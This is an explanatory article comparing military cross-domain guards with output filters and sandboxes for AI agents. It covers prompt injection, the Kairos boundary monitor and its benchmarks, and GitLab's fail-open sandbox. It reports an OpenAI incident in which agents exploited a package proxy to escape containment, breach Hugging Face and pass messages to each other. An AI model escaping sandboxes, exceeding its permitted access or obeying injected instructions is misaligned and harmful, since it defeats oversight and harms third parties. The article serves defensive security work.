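# AI agent output filters compared with cross-domain guards

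## What cross-domain guards and agent output filters do

A cross-domain guard is a device that sits between two computer networks of different sensitivity, typically a classified network and a less classified one. It checks each message before it crosses and releases only those that meet a fixed policy. Governments have built such devices since the late 1970s, mainly for military and intelligence networks. An agent output filter is a much newer mechanism that sits in a similar position, between an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software) and the systems the agent can write to. The filter can pass, change, hold or block what the agent sends or does.

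Security engineers have spent decades working on checkpoints that must work even when someone inside is trying to get past them, and people who deploy agents now have a similar problem. How much of the older engineering they can reuse depends on what a guard checks and what its designers could assume about the networks on either side.

### Two networks and a device between them

Suppose a navy keeps its ship-tracking data on a secret network, and an allied fleet with its own network needs some of that data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls the secret network the high side and the ally's network the low side. If the networks aren't connected, an officer has to copy the data onto a disk and carry it over. A guard replaces the disk by accepting a message from the high side, checking it against the policy, and sending the low side either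 an approved version or nothing.

The two networks are separate security domains. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *security domain*, is "A domain that implements a security policy and is administered by a single authority." *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department briefing, quotes a fuller version, under which a domain also operates at a single security level. A level here means a particular combination of classification, permitted recipients and handling rules. SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret data, is a domain in this sense, and so is the bus that links a vehicle's electronic controllers. Two networks with the same classification can be separate domains, for instance if one is open only to Australians. The Australian guide even counts the internet as a domain,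 though one with no defined policy and unbounded risk.

These definitions leave a guard much less to determine. It can treat anything from the secret network as secret until a rule permits its release, and one identifiable authority is entitled to write that rule.

Officials usually use the term "cross-domain solution" for the whole installation, including its logs, user accounts and one-way links. A guard is the filtering part, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre cautions that a guard alone may lack some of the protections of a full installation.

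A guard resembles a firewall, and the two overlap. A firewall generally joins networks of the same sensitivity. It forwards packets, the small units into which networks cut their traffic, and decides mostly by the service and address to which a packet belongs. Adam compares a firewall to closing doors that are normally open, and a cross-domain solution to opening doors that are normally closed. A cross-domain solution ends the connection on the high side, extracts and inspects the content, and starts a new connection on the low side. It forwards no packets, so anything odd in the original network traffic goes no further. It allows only a few services, such as mail or file transfer, and it can regrade data, which means changing the data's classification. It also has to go through testing run by the US government, whereas commercial testing is enough for a firewall.

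### A position report

Guards work best on messages with fixed fields, which military messages often have. Suppose a navy wants to share a report on a merchant ship south of Sicily with its ally. The ally is allowed to know roughly where the ship is, but not which sensor found the ship or how precisely that sensor can fix a position.

| Field | On the secret network | After the guard |
|---|---|---|
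| Classification | Secret | Secret, releasable to the ally |
| Time | 14:32 | 14:32 |
| Latitude | 36.4172 N | 36.4 N |
| Longitude | 14.8369 E | 14.8 E |
| Source | Name of the sensor | (removed) |
| Remarks | Two sentences from an analyst | (removed) |

A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 kilometres, so the ally learns the ship's north–south position to within about 6 kilometres. The policy's author chose that loss of precision, and the guard applies it to every report.

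*Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a US patent application, describes a system that can make a different version of the same message for each group of recipients. The system first splits the incoming message into fields, using a stored specification of the format. It then applies if/then rules written for a particular group. A rule can delete a field, round a number or a position, replace a value, strip out all free text, or keep only the listed fields. Before the message goes out, a separate module checks the result against a second set of rules, including whether the classification marking and the format are correct. When one person proposes a change to the rules, a second person has to approve it.

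The second check can catch a badly written rule or one that failed to run. But both sets of rules come from the same written guidance, so if that guidance permits the release of something it shouldn't, both sets will probably permit it too.

Brown and colleagues say automatic release works only when the format is well defined and controlled, the system can discard the free text, and the people in charge understand the rules that determine how sensitive each field is. The design is weaker outside those conditions. It can search text for "dirty words", such as classified code names, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such a search will not by itself stop a deliberate leak. With images, the rules act on the accompanying text and numbers, since the software cannot interpret the picture itself.

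Radiant Mercury, a US Navy guard, served over 420 sites worldwide, according to the Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012). It sanitized formatted data automatically but needed what the Navy called a reliable human reviewer for nonstandard messages. Human review has limits too, because people are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help and get worse as messages become longer or more frequent, according to the Australian guide. The automatic guard is the part people would most like to copy for agents, but its track record is mainly with formatted data, and agents write a great deal of prose.

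### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running code or sending messages. The model only produces text. A program around the model scans that text for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed form, such as the name of a mail tool followed by a recipient, subject and body. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model receives next, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

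An output filter fits naturally in the surrounding program, because that program handles every tool call before it runs. But a tool call can have effects that its text doesn't reveal. For example, the filter may receive only the request to run a script, not the network connections the script opens. An agent can also write a file that another program later sends out. Even a web search sends the search terms to an outside company. A link in an agent's answer can carry data in its address, and the user's browser sends that data to the address's owner when it fetches the link.

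Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider places instructions in material that an agent reads, causing the agent to follow them. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but this learned tendency can fail. The attacker can do this without an account on the victim's systems, for example by sending an email that the agent will open.

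Suppose a manufacturer has an agent buy 2,000 valves. The agent can read company mail, which contains the specifications and the record of earlier orders, and it can write to an outside supplier. The head of purchasing has told it to pay no more than $45 a valve. The supplier has asked for $52, and the agent has opened with an offer of $38. A supplier who learned of the $45 ceiling would have little reason to settle for less. If the leak raised the price from $41 to $45, it would cost the company $8,000.

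Even without an attacker, the agent might reveal the ceiling by writing that $45 is the most the company can pay, because in many conversations that would be helpful and honest. Or the supplier's message might contain a prompt injection, such as a line in white type on a white background that asks any automated assistant to attach all internal correspondence about the budget.

A guard designed for position reports would work poorly on this letter. A rule can delete the sensor's name because it has its own field, but the price ceiling has no such field. A filter could search outgoing mail for "45", but it would miss a letter saying that the agent's manager won't go beyond the mid-forties. A harder problem is that the company wants the ceiling to influence the letters, since an agent that ignored it would bargain badly, so each offer gives the supplier some evidence about where the ceiling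 is. The policy's author can decide how precise the coordinates in a position report should be, but it is much less clear how to limit what a negotiating letter reveals.

### Four principles and the reference monitor

The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists more than twenty principles for cross-domain systems. Many concern malware, network protocols or administration. Four bear most directly on agents, and they can be put as follows:

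1. One route out means that every message leaving the protected network passes through the guard, and that no other path to the outside exists.
2. Denial by default means that nothing leaves unless the policy expressly permits it.
3. Small trusted code means that the software which must work correctly for the protection to hold is small and simple enough for people to examine completely.
4. Separate certification means that a body independent of the guard's developer assesses the guard before it goes into service.

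The principles support one another. A strict policy achieves little if a second cable runs around the guard, and an assessor cannot reach a firm verdict on software too large to examine. Denial by default also applies when a component stops working. Under the Australian guide, a data channel should then fail closed, meaning that it blocks everything. US certification centres on a laboratory assessment, and a modified guard has to return to the laboratory.

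Much of this goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Until then the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson and his panel considered a different threat, namely a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run programs of his own. They proposed a reference monitor: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. It had to satisfy three conditions:

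- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can rely on a check that the user under suspicion is able to alter.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must satisfy the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

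The panel applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. The operating system could itself be considered the monitor, but it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had broken into the system.

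An agent under prompt injection is much like the user the panel had in mind. It has legitimate access to the company's mail, may be able to run programs, and is temporarily acting for someone else. The Honeywell fault has a direct parallel in a company that filters its agent's mail but lets the agent's scripts open any network connection. However good the mail filter is, it is not always invoked.

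The three conditions and the four principles don't match one for one. The requirement to invoke the monitor every time corresponds to one route out, and the limit on size corresponds to small trusted code and provides the basis for certification. Tamper-proofing is not a separate principle among the four, though it matters a good deal for agents because some can edit the files that configure their own environment. A list of permitted uses implies denial by default. A reference monitor doesn't inspect content. It can establish that the purchasing agent may write to the supplier, so it would allow the letter disclosing the ceiling. A guard also examines what the message contains, so it is a more demanding model for an output filter than access control alone.

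### Matching the parts

The comparison can be made part by part, with the purchasing agent as the test case.

| Part of the guard's setting | Nearest thing for the purchasing agent | Clear counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Protected network, at one security level | The mail, files and instructions that the agent can read | Partly |
| Outside network, with a known level | The supplier, plus any other address the agent can reach | Partly |
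| Message format, with a schema of permitted fields | Named values in a tool call, such as recipient or quantity | Only for the named values |
| Label, in a classification field on each message | Nothing on ordinary company mail | No |
| Releasing authority | The employee, the company or the agent's developer | No |

An agent's working material only partly matches the protected network behind a guard, because no single security level fits all of it. A mailbox holds public price lists, confidential budgets and the supplier's own messages, which may be hostile. A guard treats everything on a secret network as secret, but if the company treated everything in the mailbox as confidential, the agent could hardly write to the supplier at all. The proper recipient can also change from one message to the next. The budget may go to the finance department or the company's auditor, and the supplier may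 see the specifications.

Tool calls have something like a message format. The recipient of an email or the quantity in an order is a named value that a filter can check against a schema, a written description of which fields may appear and what they may contain. The body of the email is also a named value, but it can contain anything.

The missing label may be the most serious gap. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises that fixed-format messages carry their classification in a dedicated field, which the guard checks against the classifications the destination may receive. The email in which the head of purchasing sets the ceiling has no such field. A company could label its mail, and software could add some labels automatically, for example by recording where each piece of text came from. Someone would still have to decide how to label a sentence that the agent composed from several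 sources.

It is also unclear who that person is. In a guarded network, an approver who releases a message must know the information and vouch for its release. With the purchasing agent, the head of purchasing set the ceiling, another employee may have started the task, and a technical department may have configured the filter without knowing about the valves. Each has only part of the knowledge or authority. If the company lets the agent decide whether its own letter can be sent, the releasing authority is no longer separate from the sender.

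### Leaks and harmful actions

An agent's output filter is meant to stop both leaks, such as disclosing the price ceiling, and harmful actions, such as ordering 20,000 valves instead of 2,000. The mistaken order goes to an approved supplier in the correct format and discloses no secret, so a filter that looked only for confidential data would pass it.

Guards that send data outward were built chiefly to prevent leaks, but their designers also considered harm passing from the low side to the high side, usually from malicious software. The Australian guide also describes a combined attack, in which someone on the low side sends malicious software to the high side so that it can send data back. A prompt injection against the purchasing agent works the same way, with an English sentence in place of the software. A guard can often neutralise a dangerous file by converting it to another format,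 which changes the underlying bytes but keeps the meaning. This works less well against prompt injection, because an injected instruction does its damage through its meaning. The defence therefore depends more on the filter that checks the agent's output.

Harmful actions also require a different kind of check. To stop a leak, a guard can delete a field and send the rest. Deleting a field from an order makes it either invalid or a different order, so the filter will usually have to block a harmful order or hold it for a person to review. Whether an action is harmful also often depends on facts outside the message. A fixed limit of 2,500 valves would catch the order for 20,000, but not a second order for 2,000 placed by mistake the next day, unless the filter also kept a record of the first order. A change to the supplier's bank details could be routine or fraudulent, and the request may look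 the same in both cases.

Guards already handle some commands. Adam lists command-and-control traffic between the parts of a weapon system among their uses. An order is also incoming data for the system that receives it, and the Australian guide recommends different arrangements of checks for incoming and outgoing data. Agent filters could likewise use one set of checks for what a message discloses and another for what it causes. Both sets will often have to examine the same message. If the agent writes to the supplier and accepts $45 a valve, the letter commits the company to paying $90,000 and also reveals that the ceiling was at least that high.

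## A single route out: the Kairos monitor and OpenAI's package proxy

A filter on the purchasing agent's letters protects the $45 ceiling only if the supplier can't learn it some other way. The designers of a guard can mostly check this by tracing cables, because a classified network has few outside connections and someone had to approve each one. An agent's connections are harder to count, and many exist for purposes other than sending messages.

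### Counting the routes

The purchasing agent could affect the outside world in at least six ways.

| Route | What leaves | Why a mail filter misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The values in the call, such as a quantity or a comment | An order form has a text field too |
| Web request | The address, plus any search terms or form contents | The request goes straight to the website |
| Name lookup | The name of the computer that a program wants to contact | The query goes to name servers, not mail servers |
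| Package download | The name and version of a piece of software | The request goes to a package server, which may have its own internet connection |
| Content in the user's client | A link or image in the agent's answer | The user's browser fetches it, outside the agent's environment |
| Message to another agent | Any text | The other agent may have routes that this one lacks |

Name lookups are probably the least familiar of these. Computers find each other by number, so before a program contacts a website, it has to look up the site's number through a name server. If that server doesn't have the number, it forwards the request, which eventually reaches a server controlled by the name's owner. The owner can then see which name the program looked up, even if a firewall blocks the program from connecting to the site.

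One can test whether a filter is a chokepoint by drawing every system as a dot, with an arrow to each system it can send data to. The filter is a chokepoint if erasing its dot leaves no path from the agent to the outside. A mail filter fails this test if the agent can run a script that opens a web connection. The remaining path may also be indirect, going from the agent to a package server and from there to the internet.

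Security engineers use the term complete mediation for Anderson's condition that the monitor must always be invoked, applied to every route. A company could try to meet this requirement with a separate filter on each of the six routes, but the list changes whenever someone gives the agent a new tool or connects a new service to its network. Alternatively, the company could enclose the agent in an environment with very few routes out and check those.

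### The boundary around a Kairos agent

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built an enclosure of this kind for coding agents. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system. The monitor runs on the host, the computer that operates the virtual machine, where the agent should be unable to alter it. Three channels cross the boundary:

- The file channel leads to the user's working directory. A program on the host carries out every file operation that the agent requests there.
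- The network channel leads to a proxy, a program that forwards network requests for others. A firewall rule sends all outbound traffic to the proxy, which decrypts it so that the monitor can read it.
- The control channel is the agent's terminal, which brings in the user's task and returns the agent's answer.

The monitor intercepts the agent's file operations and network requests at the boundary, whether they come from a tool call or a script the agent has just written. It has no access to the agent's model or reasoning and doesn't need it, so the agent can be a closed commercial product. For each intercepted action, the monitor records the channel, direction, operation, file or address, and content. Every decision takes into account the whole trace of these records so far.

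Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorization. Confinement means that nothing the agent does takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, and nothing the monitor refuses ever becomes visible there. Authorization means deciding what to release. Confinement should hold even if the model is actively hostile, but authorization depends on the policy and on judgement, so the researchers could only measure how well it works. In a guard, the position on the cable provides confinement and the rules provide authorization.

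Confinement still assumes that the agent cannot escape the virtual machine, that the host and the monitor work correctly, and that there is no fourth channel. The researchers also assume, rather than show, that the trusted code is small enough to validate. But confinement no longer depends on the agent's cooperation. A filter inside the program that handles tool calls covers only the tools declared to it, and must be refitted whenever the developer changes that program.

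Two openings remain by design. One is the connection to the model provider, which the agent needs because the largest models run on their developers' servers. The monitor decrypts and logs that traffic but lets all of it through, on the assumption that the provider isn't working with the attacker. If the provider also ran web searches for the model on its own servers, those searches would presumably never reach the monitor as separate requests. An operator can close this opening by running the model inside the virtual machine.

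The other opening is the agent's answer to the user. Hempel and colleagues treat harm from the answer's text as out of scope, and the monitor doesn't hold the answer, so a link in it could still carry data out. They also exclude covert channels and don't discuss name lookups separately. Of the six routes, Kairos covers tool calls, web requests and package downloads well. It also covers messages to other agents when these travel over the network or through shared files. It doesn't cover content in the user's client, which needs a control elsewhere.

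### What Kairos releases, refuses and holds

The operator, meaning whoever deploys the monitor, writes a short policy file. It names the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. The monitor then works through three checks for each outgoing effect:

1. It refuses the effect if an explicit rule forbids it. Deleting a repository's history is an example.
2. It checks that the values steering the effect, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source. Other content can come from anywhere, since a summary of an email has to contain some of the email.
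3. It checks that the destination has clearance for any sensitive data in the effect.

The monitor releases the effect immediately if the origin and the clearance are both acceptable, and defers it otherwise. Suppose the head of purchasing types the supplier's web address into the task. The monitor immediately allows a request to that address carrying only public data, but it defers the same request to an address that the agent found in an email.

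The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the boundary. It treats a steering value *x* as trusted if the agent has received some value *t* from a trusted source such that norm(*x*) = norm(*t*), where norm lowercases text and removes spaces. For sensitive data, the monitor searches the outgoing content for any token (roughly, any word or number) that the agent has read from a sensitive source.

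If these comparisons miss a trusted value, the monitor delays a legitimate effect, but if they miss a secret, the monitor releases it. The check can therefore be weak even when nothing can bypass the monitor. For example, even with the budget email marked as sensitive, Kairos might well release the letter that mentions the mid-forties.

How the monitor defers an effect depends on whether anyone can undo it. It applies file changes in a separate layer that only the agent sees and leaves the real directory unchanged. It holds a network request that changes something, such as an order, at the proxy and gives the agent a stand-in reply so it can continue. A request to fetch a page can't wait this way because the agent needs the contents, so somebody has to decide whether to allow it before it goes out.

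Waiting helps when the first step of an attack looks like ordinary work. In Hempel and colleagues' example, an agent sets up a software project by following a guide from the web. One step is to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the project. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing every such script would disrupt normal work. Kairos puts the script in the temporary layer and lets the agent continue. When the script later runs and tries to send out a private key, Kairos refuses the transmission, and the attempt is good evidence for discarding the script too.

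A "decision oracle", which can be a person, another policy engine or a language model, decides whether to allow the deferred effects. In the experiments it was a separate language model without tools, which received the user's task, the policy, the trace, the deferred effects and the outside text they depended on. It also received a description of each value's origin in plain words, because the researchers found that a model treats a label such as "untrusted" as a verdict. The oracle can release deferred effects but cannot overturn the policy's refusals. If its answer is unreadable or the call to it fails, the monitor refuses the effect.

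The division of labour resembles Radiant Mercury's, with the oracle in place of the human reviewer. But the oracle has to read text that an attacker may have written, so a language model in that role is itself open to prompt injection.

The prototype can keep only one group of held effects open at a time. The oracle must decide on that group before the prototype can hold another effect or the agent can send out anything based on a stand-in reply. The monitor can discard files and requests, but it can't erase the stand-in reply from the agent's memory, so it tells the agent which effects it withheld and instructs it to continue with the rest of the task.

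### Tests with simulated tools

Hempel and colleagues evaluated Kairos on three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in simulated applications such as banking and workplace chat, and 629 cases in which an injected instruction is meant to divert the agent. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases, and its agents have to revise their plans as they learn more. AutoDojo takes 389 of the AgentDojo cases and adds an attacker that rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. The table gives percentages.

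| Benchmark and agent | Attacks that succeed: undefended / Kairos | Tasks completed, no attack: undefended / Kairos | Tasks completed under attack: undefended / Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0 / 2.7 | 82.7 / 85.1 | 59.8 / 69.5 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8 / 1.7 | 53.3 / 51.7 | 55.5 / 37.1 |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4 / 8.8 | 66.7 / 65.3 | Not reported |

The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the benchmarks' own publications, and the researchers ran each configuration of Kairos once, so a difference of two or three points means little. The reductions in attack success are far larger, and two other agent models showed the same pattern on AgentDojo.

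Other defences tested on AgentDojo either let more attacks succeed or completed fewer tasks. Progent, which limits tool calls under a policy that a language model writes for each task, let 11.5% of attacks succeed and completed 78.2% of tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL, which fixes its program from the user's request before reading outside material, let only 0.2% of attacks succeed but completed 38.0% of tasks.

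The researchers also removed the oracle, so that the monitor refused everything the policy could not approve. This version of Kairos is the closest to a guard. Attack success did not change measurably, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell by half, from 85.1% to 42.7%. The oracle had fairly few effects to judge, since the policy alone released 83% of them in the runs without attacks, and it wrongly refused only one of the rest.

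I would be wary of applying "no visible cost" beyond AgentDojo, where the attack text was not written with the oracle in mind.

 

On AutoDojo, where the attacker adapts, the attacks that still worked involved tasks that told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacker could observe only whether an attack had succeeded, so Hempel and colleagues consider 8.8% a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who knows the system.

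On AgentDyn, Kairos agents under attack completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for undefended agents, because later steps often needed something the monitor was holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. The researchers' main score does not reflect this loss because it excludes tasks completed under attack. It multiplies the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that fail, which gives 0.851 × 0.973 ≈ 0.83 for Kairos on AgentDojo.

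The most important limit is that the benchmarks did not test the boundary itself. They simulate their tools in memory, so the agent had no virtual machine to act through, and an adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The results therefore test the policy and the oracle, but provide almost no evidence about whether an agent could get around the monitor. The adapter also gave the monitor each tool's name and arguments, whereas a deployed monitor would receive only file operations and network requests and could perform worse. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and regard filters at the tool interface, which have more information about meaning but cover fewer routes, as a complement to Kairos.

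The speed tests did use the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request. This delay is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens processed by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% with them.

### A permitted way out at OpenAI

Kairos assumes that there is no unmonitored path out. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows how such an assumption can fail in an environment that the company's engineers had tested.

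OpenAI ran its models in containers, isolated software environments that it created for each run. An agent in a container could have a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container, with rules that varied by task. Some tasks were supposed to have no internet access.

Many tasks nevertheless needed software packages, ready-made components that programmers normally download from public registries. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact those registries directly, so it supplied packages through its own proxy, a product called Artifactory. Some tasks could also get web content, under central controls, through a service called WebCache. OpenAI intended these arrangements to prevent uncontrolled traffic and to record which model had contacted what.

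OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the proxy, Artifactory, had internet access so that it could download packages. During a test of hacking ability, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the proxy to reach the internet, and then broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's block on direct connections worked, and on 9 July it stopped one agent's attempt to reach the internet. But the container still had a path to the internet through Artifactory, the package proxy, which was supposed to carry only packages. Agents could send other requests through it, so that restriction evidently depended on the software they had broken. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could also leave messages for one another in the proxy.

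OpenAI had already repaired the proxy once. On 5 July its staff found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable functions. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began to exploit a separate flaw. The repair had fixed a fault in the proxy but had not changed its position in the network.

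These agents were an unusually severe test of a boundary because their task was to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A purchasing agent is much less likely to attack its package server, but the boundary would be no stronger if it did.

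### Controls that fail separately

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking the hacking test and denying all outbound network access to the research containers. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. It also required every container workload to run in a microVM, the kind of enclosure Kairos uses.

OpenAI's longer-term changes cover both direct and indirect paths to the internet. The company is limiting outbound traffic to a small set of approved destinations and barring high-risk workloads from the internet, including through other services. Those workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only when a task requires it. OpenAI also plans to isolate, restrict or replace supporting services such as package servers. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster of computers will each have an independent layer of network isolation. Further controls should stop a workload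 from changing its own network boundary.

OpenAI argues against assuming that any single control is fully robust, because models can now find unknown flaws and may attack the controls themselves. It wants several independent controls for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

A second filter adds much less protection when it shares weaknesses with the first. Suppose each filter fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, both fail against 1%. If half of each filter's failures come from something they share, such as a software library or an administrator's password, both fail against slightly more than 5%. These figures are invented, and a persistent attacker doesn't behave like a random fault, but the information sanitizer of Brown and colleagues had a similar weakness because both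 of its rule sets came from the same written guidance.

Detection can be independent of a network boundary because it works from different evidence. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does little unless someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity and responders traced it to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

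### A sequence of functions

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had moved in a similar direction two months before the incident. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), published in May, describes cross domain as an approach to understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the central idea as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones with different levels of trust.

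The main reason is that the NCSC's guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or buy exploits for unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. If an organisation relies on a single appliance, these attackers need to find a flaw in only one product. According to Digital Watch, the agency also cites supply-chain risks and the use of AI to discover weaknesses.

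The other, practical reason is that organisations now want to import documents, hold video calls and use services hosted elsewhere, and these flows need different checks. The NCSC's earlier guidance consisted of 13 principles, each describing how a cross-domain solution should protect against a type of attack, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. The new guidance largely replaces them and starts from the data flow.

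This partly follows existing practice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a cross-domain solution can be one integrated appliance but more commonly consists of separate technologies or sub-systems.

A pipeline also keeps the chokepoint. If every message has to pass through a format converter, then a content check, then a one-way link, removing any one of the three cuts the path. The design therefore has three chokepoints in a row, and an attacker who takes over one still faces the others. The NCSC does give up the idea that all traffic should pass through the same box. With separate pipelines for documents, video and service requests, removing a single component no longer cuts every path, though removing all the pipelines does. Complete mediation is still possible, but someone has to keep an accurate map of the flows, because a flow missing from the map has no pipeline.

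OpenAI's package service could have used one computer with internet access to download approved packages, a second to check them, and a one-way link to deliver them to a store inside the research network. The store would have no internet connection, so an agent that took control of it would gain no direct way out. This would be less convenient for agents, which could install only what was already in the store. A request for a new package would be an outgoing message and would need its own check.

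Like Artifactory, the Kairos proxy has its own internet connection and processes traffic from an agent that may be hostile. Hempel and colleagues assume that the proxy works correctly, and their confinement guarantees depend on this. An operator who doubts the assumption could place a separately administered firewall beyond the host and allow only the destinations the task needs. An agent that broke the proxy would then still be limited to those destinations.

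## Default denial by destination: GitLab's agent sandbox and the Copilot leak

Once an agent's traffic passes through a single point, someone has to decide what to let through. A guard limits both where a message may go and what it may contain. For example, the guard for the navy's position reports sends them only to the ally's network and includes only the fields that a rule permits. A system can have either control without the other.

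Suppose the company lets its purchasing agent contact only the supplier. Denial by destination would stop the agent from sending the valve specifications to a stranger, even though it could properly send the same text to the supplier. It would not stop the agent from telling the supplier about the $45 ceiling, because the supplier is an allowed destination, and only denial by content could block that message.

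Most agent products filter output mainly by destination. Software can compare an address with a list quickly and reliably, whereas recognising a price ceiling in a paragraph of prose takes judgement. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, says the network filter in its agent sandbox restricts which web domains a program can contact but doesn't inspect the traffic. A web domain is the part of a web address that names the site, such as example.com, and is unrelated to a security domain.

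### GitLab's list of destinations

GitLab is a platform where programmers store, review and test code. Customers can also assign some of this work to agents, in jobs GitLab calls flows. A flow might edit a program and propose the change for review. Each flow runs on a runner, a computer that carries out automated jobs for the customer's projects.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, as of December 2026, describes the protection around a flow. Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a program from the AI developer Anthropic, starts the flow inside a restricted environment. It intercepts every outgoing network request and checks the web domain against an allowlist. It also stops the flow from reading the keys used to log in to other computers, and limits where the flow can write files. The flow can't write to the directory that holds the sandbox's settings, which partly meets Anderson's condition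 that a monitor be tamper-proof.

Four destinations are always on the list, and nobody can remove them:

- the flow's own machine
- the computer that hosts the flow's container
- the customer's GitLab installation, which may be gitlab.com itself
- the GitLab service that coordinates the flow.

The sandbox denies every other destination until someone adds it. An administrator can't add a bare asterisk, which would permit the whole internet, but can add a pattern such as *.example.com, which covers every site under that name. The settings accept only web domains, so they can't restrict which pages a flow requests or what it sends.

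The administrator of an installation, or the owner of a top-level group on gitlab.com, sets a baseline of up to 500 permitted web domains for all the projects underneath. A checkbox switches between flexible mode, in which the people who run a project can add destinations, and strict mode, in which GitLab ignores their additions but still accepts further prohibitions. Strict mode is closer to a cross-domain guard, where the people who want to send messages don't write the release policy.

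Projects make their changes in a configuration file kept alongside the code. GitLab reads this file only from the project's main branch, so an edit has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* adds that the project's branch rules and approval procedure protect the file. An agent that can propose code changes could presumably also propose a longer allowlist, but it couldn't adopt one if the project requires a person to approve each merge. Brown and colleagues' information sanitizer similarly requires a second person to approve every change.

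Destinations added in bulk may get less scrutiny than those added individually. One optional setting adds about 170 allowed destinations, mostly package registries and programming tools. GitLab leaves the setting off by default and warns that an agent could use these destinations to send data out. They include general storage services at Amazon and Google, where any customer can rent space, so someone who turns on the setting to let an agent install Python packages also permits requests to strangers' storage.

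### When the sandbox cannot start

A filter needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Under the Australian guide, a guard should fail closed, but GitLab's sandbox originally failed open, letting traffic through unchecked.

The sandbox can start only if the job's software image includes the runtime and the job has the operating-system privileges needed to create a restricted environment. When either was missing, the flow ran anyway, and GitLab put a warning in the job's log. GitLab itself says, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." The job could then reach any destination that its runner could reach, even if an administrator had written a strict allowlist, because no program was enforcing it.

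GitLab included the fallback to keep flows running, and a fault in protective software can stop legitimate work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes such a case on 3 June. A change to the default configuration had made flows depend on a kind of long-lived connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. New projects, and others that had kept the default setup, couldn't start flows with the sandbox on. The fallback didn't apply because the sandbox itself had started. But customers who had changed nothing lost the service because of an incompatibility in a security component. A vendor that has dealt with a few such incidents will be tempted to let jobs continue.

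A warning makes up for little of the lost protection, because the flow continues without waiting for anyone to read it. An agent can send out a file in seconds, and a developer whose flow has succeeded has no particular reason to open the log. Failing open also means that an attacker who can't get a request past the filter may be able to get data out by stopping the filter from starting. If a guard fails closed, the same attack causes an outage but releases nothing.

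In version 19.6, GitLab added an option named "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With the option on, a job that can't start the sandbox stops with an error. The option applies to every project in the group or installation, and a project can't override it in its configuration file. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8, so for several versions customers had no such option to make it fail closed. The old behaviour continues wherever nobody has turned the option on.

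GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image or run a script before the flow. The requirement works by looking in the job for a command called srt, the short name of the sandbox runtime, and the image or script controls which program runs under that name. It could be an altered copy, or a different program that imposes no restrictions. This can happen without malice on the developer's part. A developer might replace the command to get a failing job working, or use an image that somebody else had tampered with.

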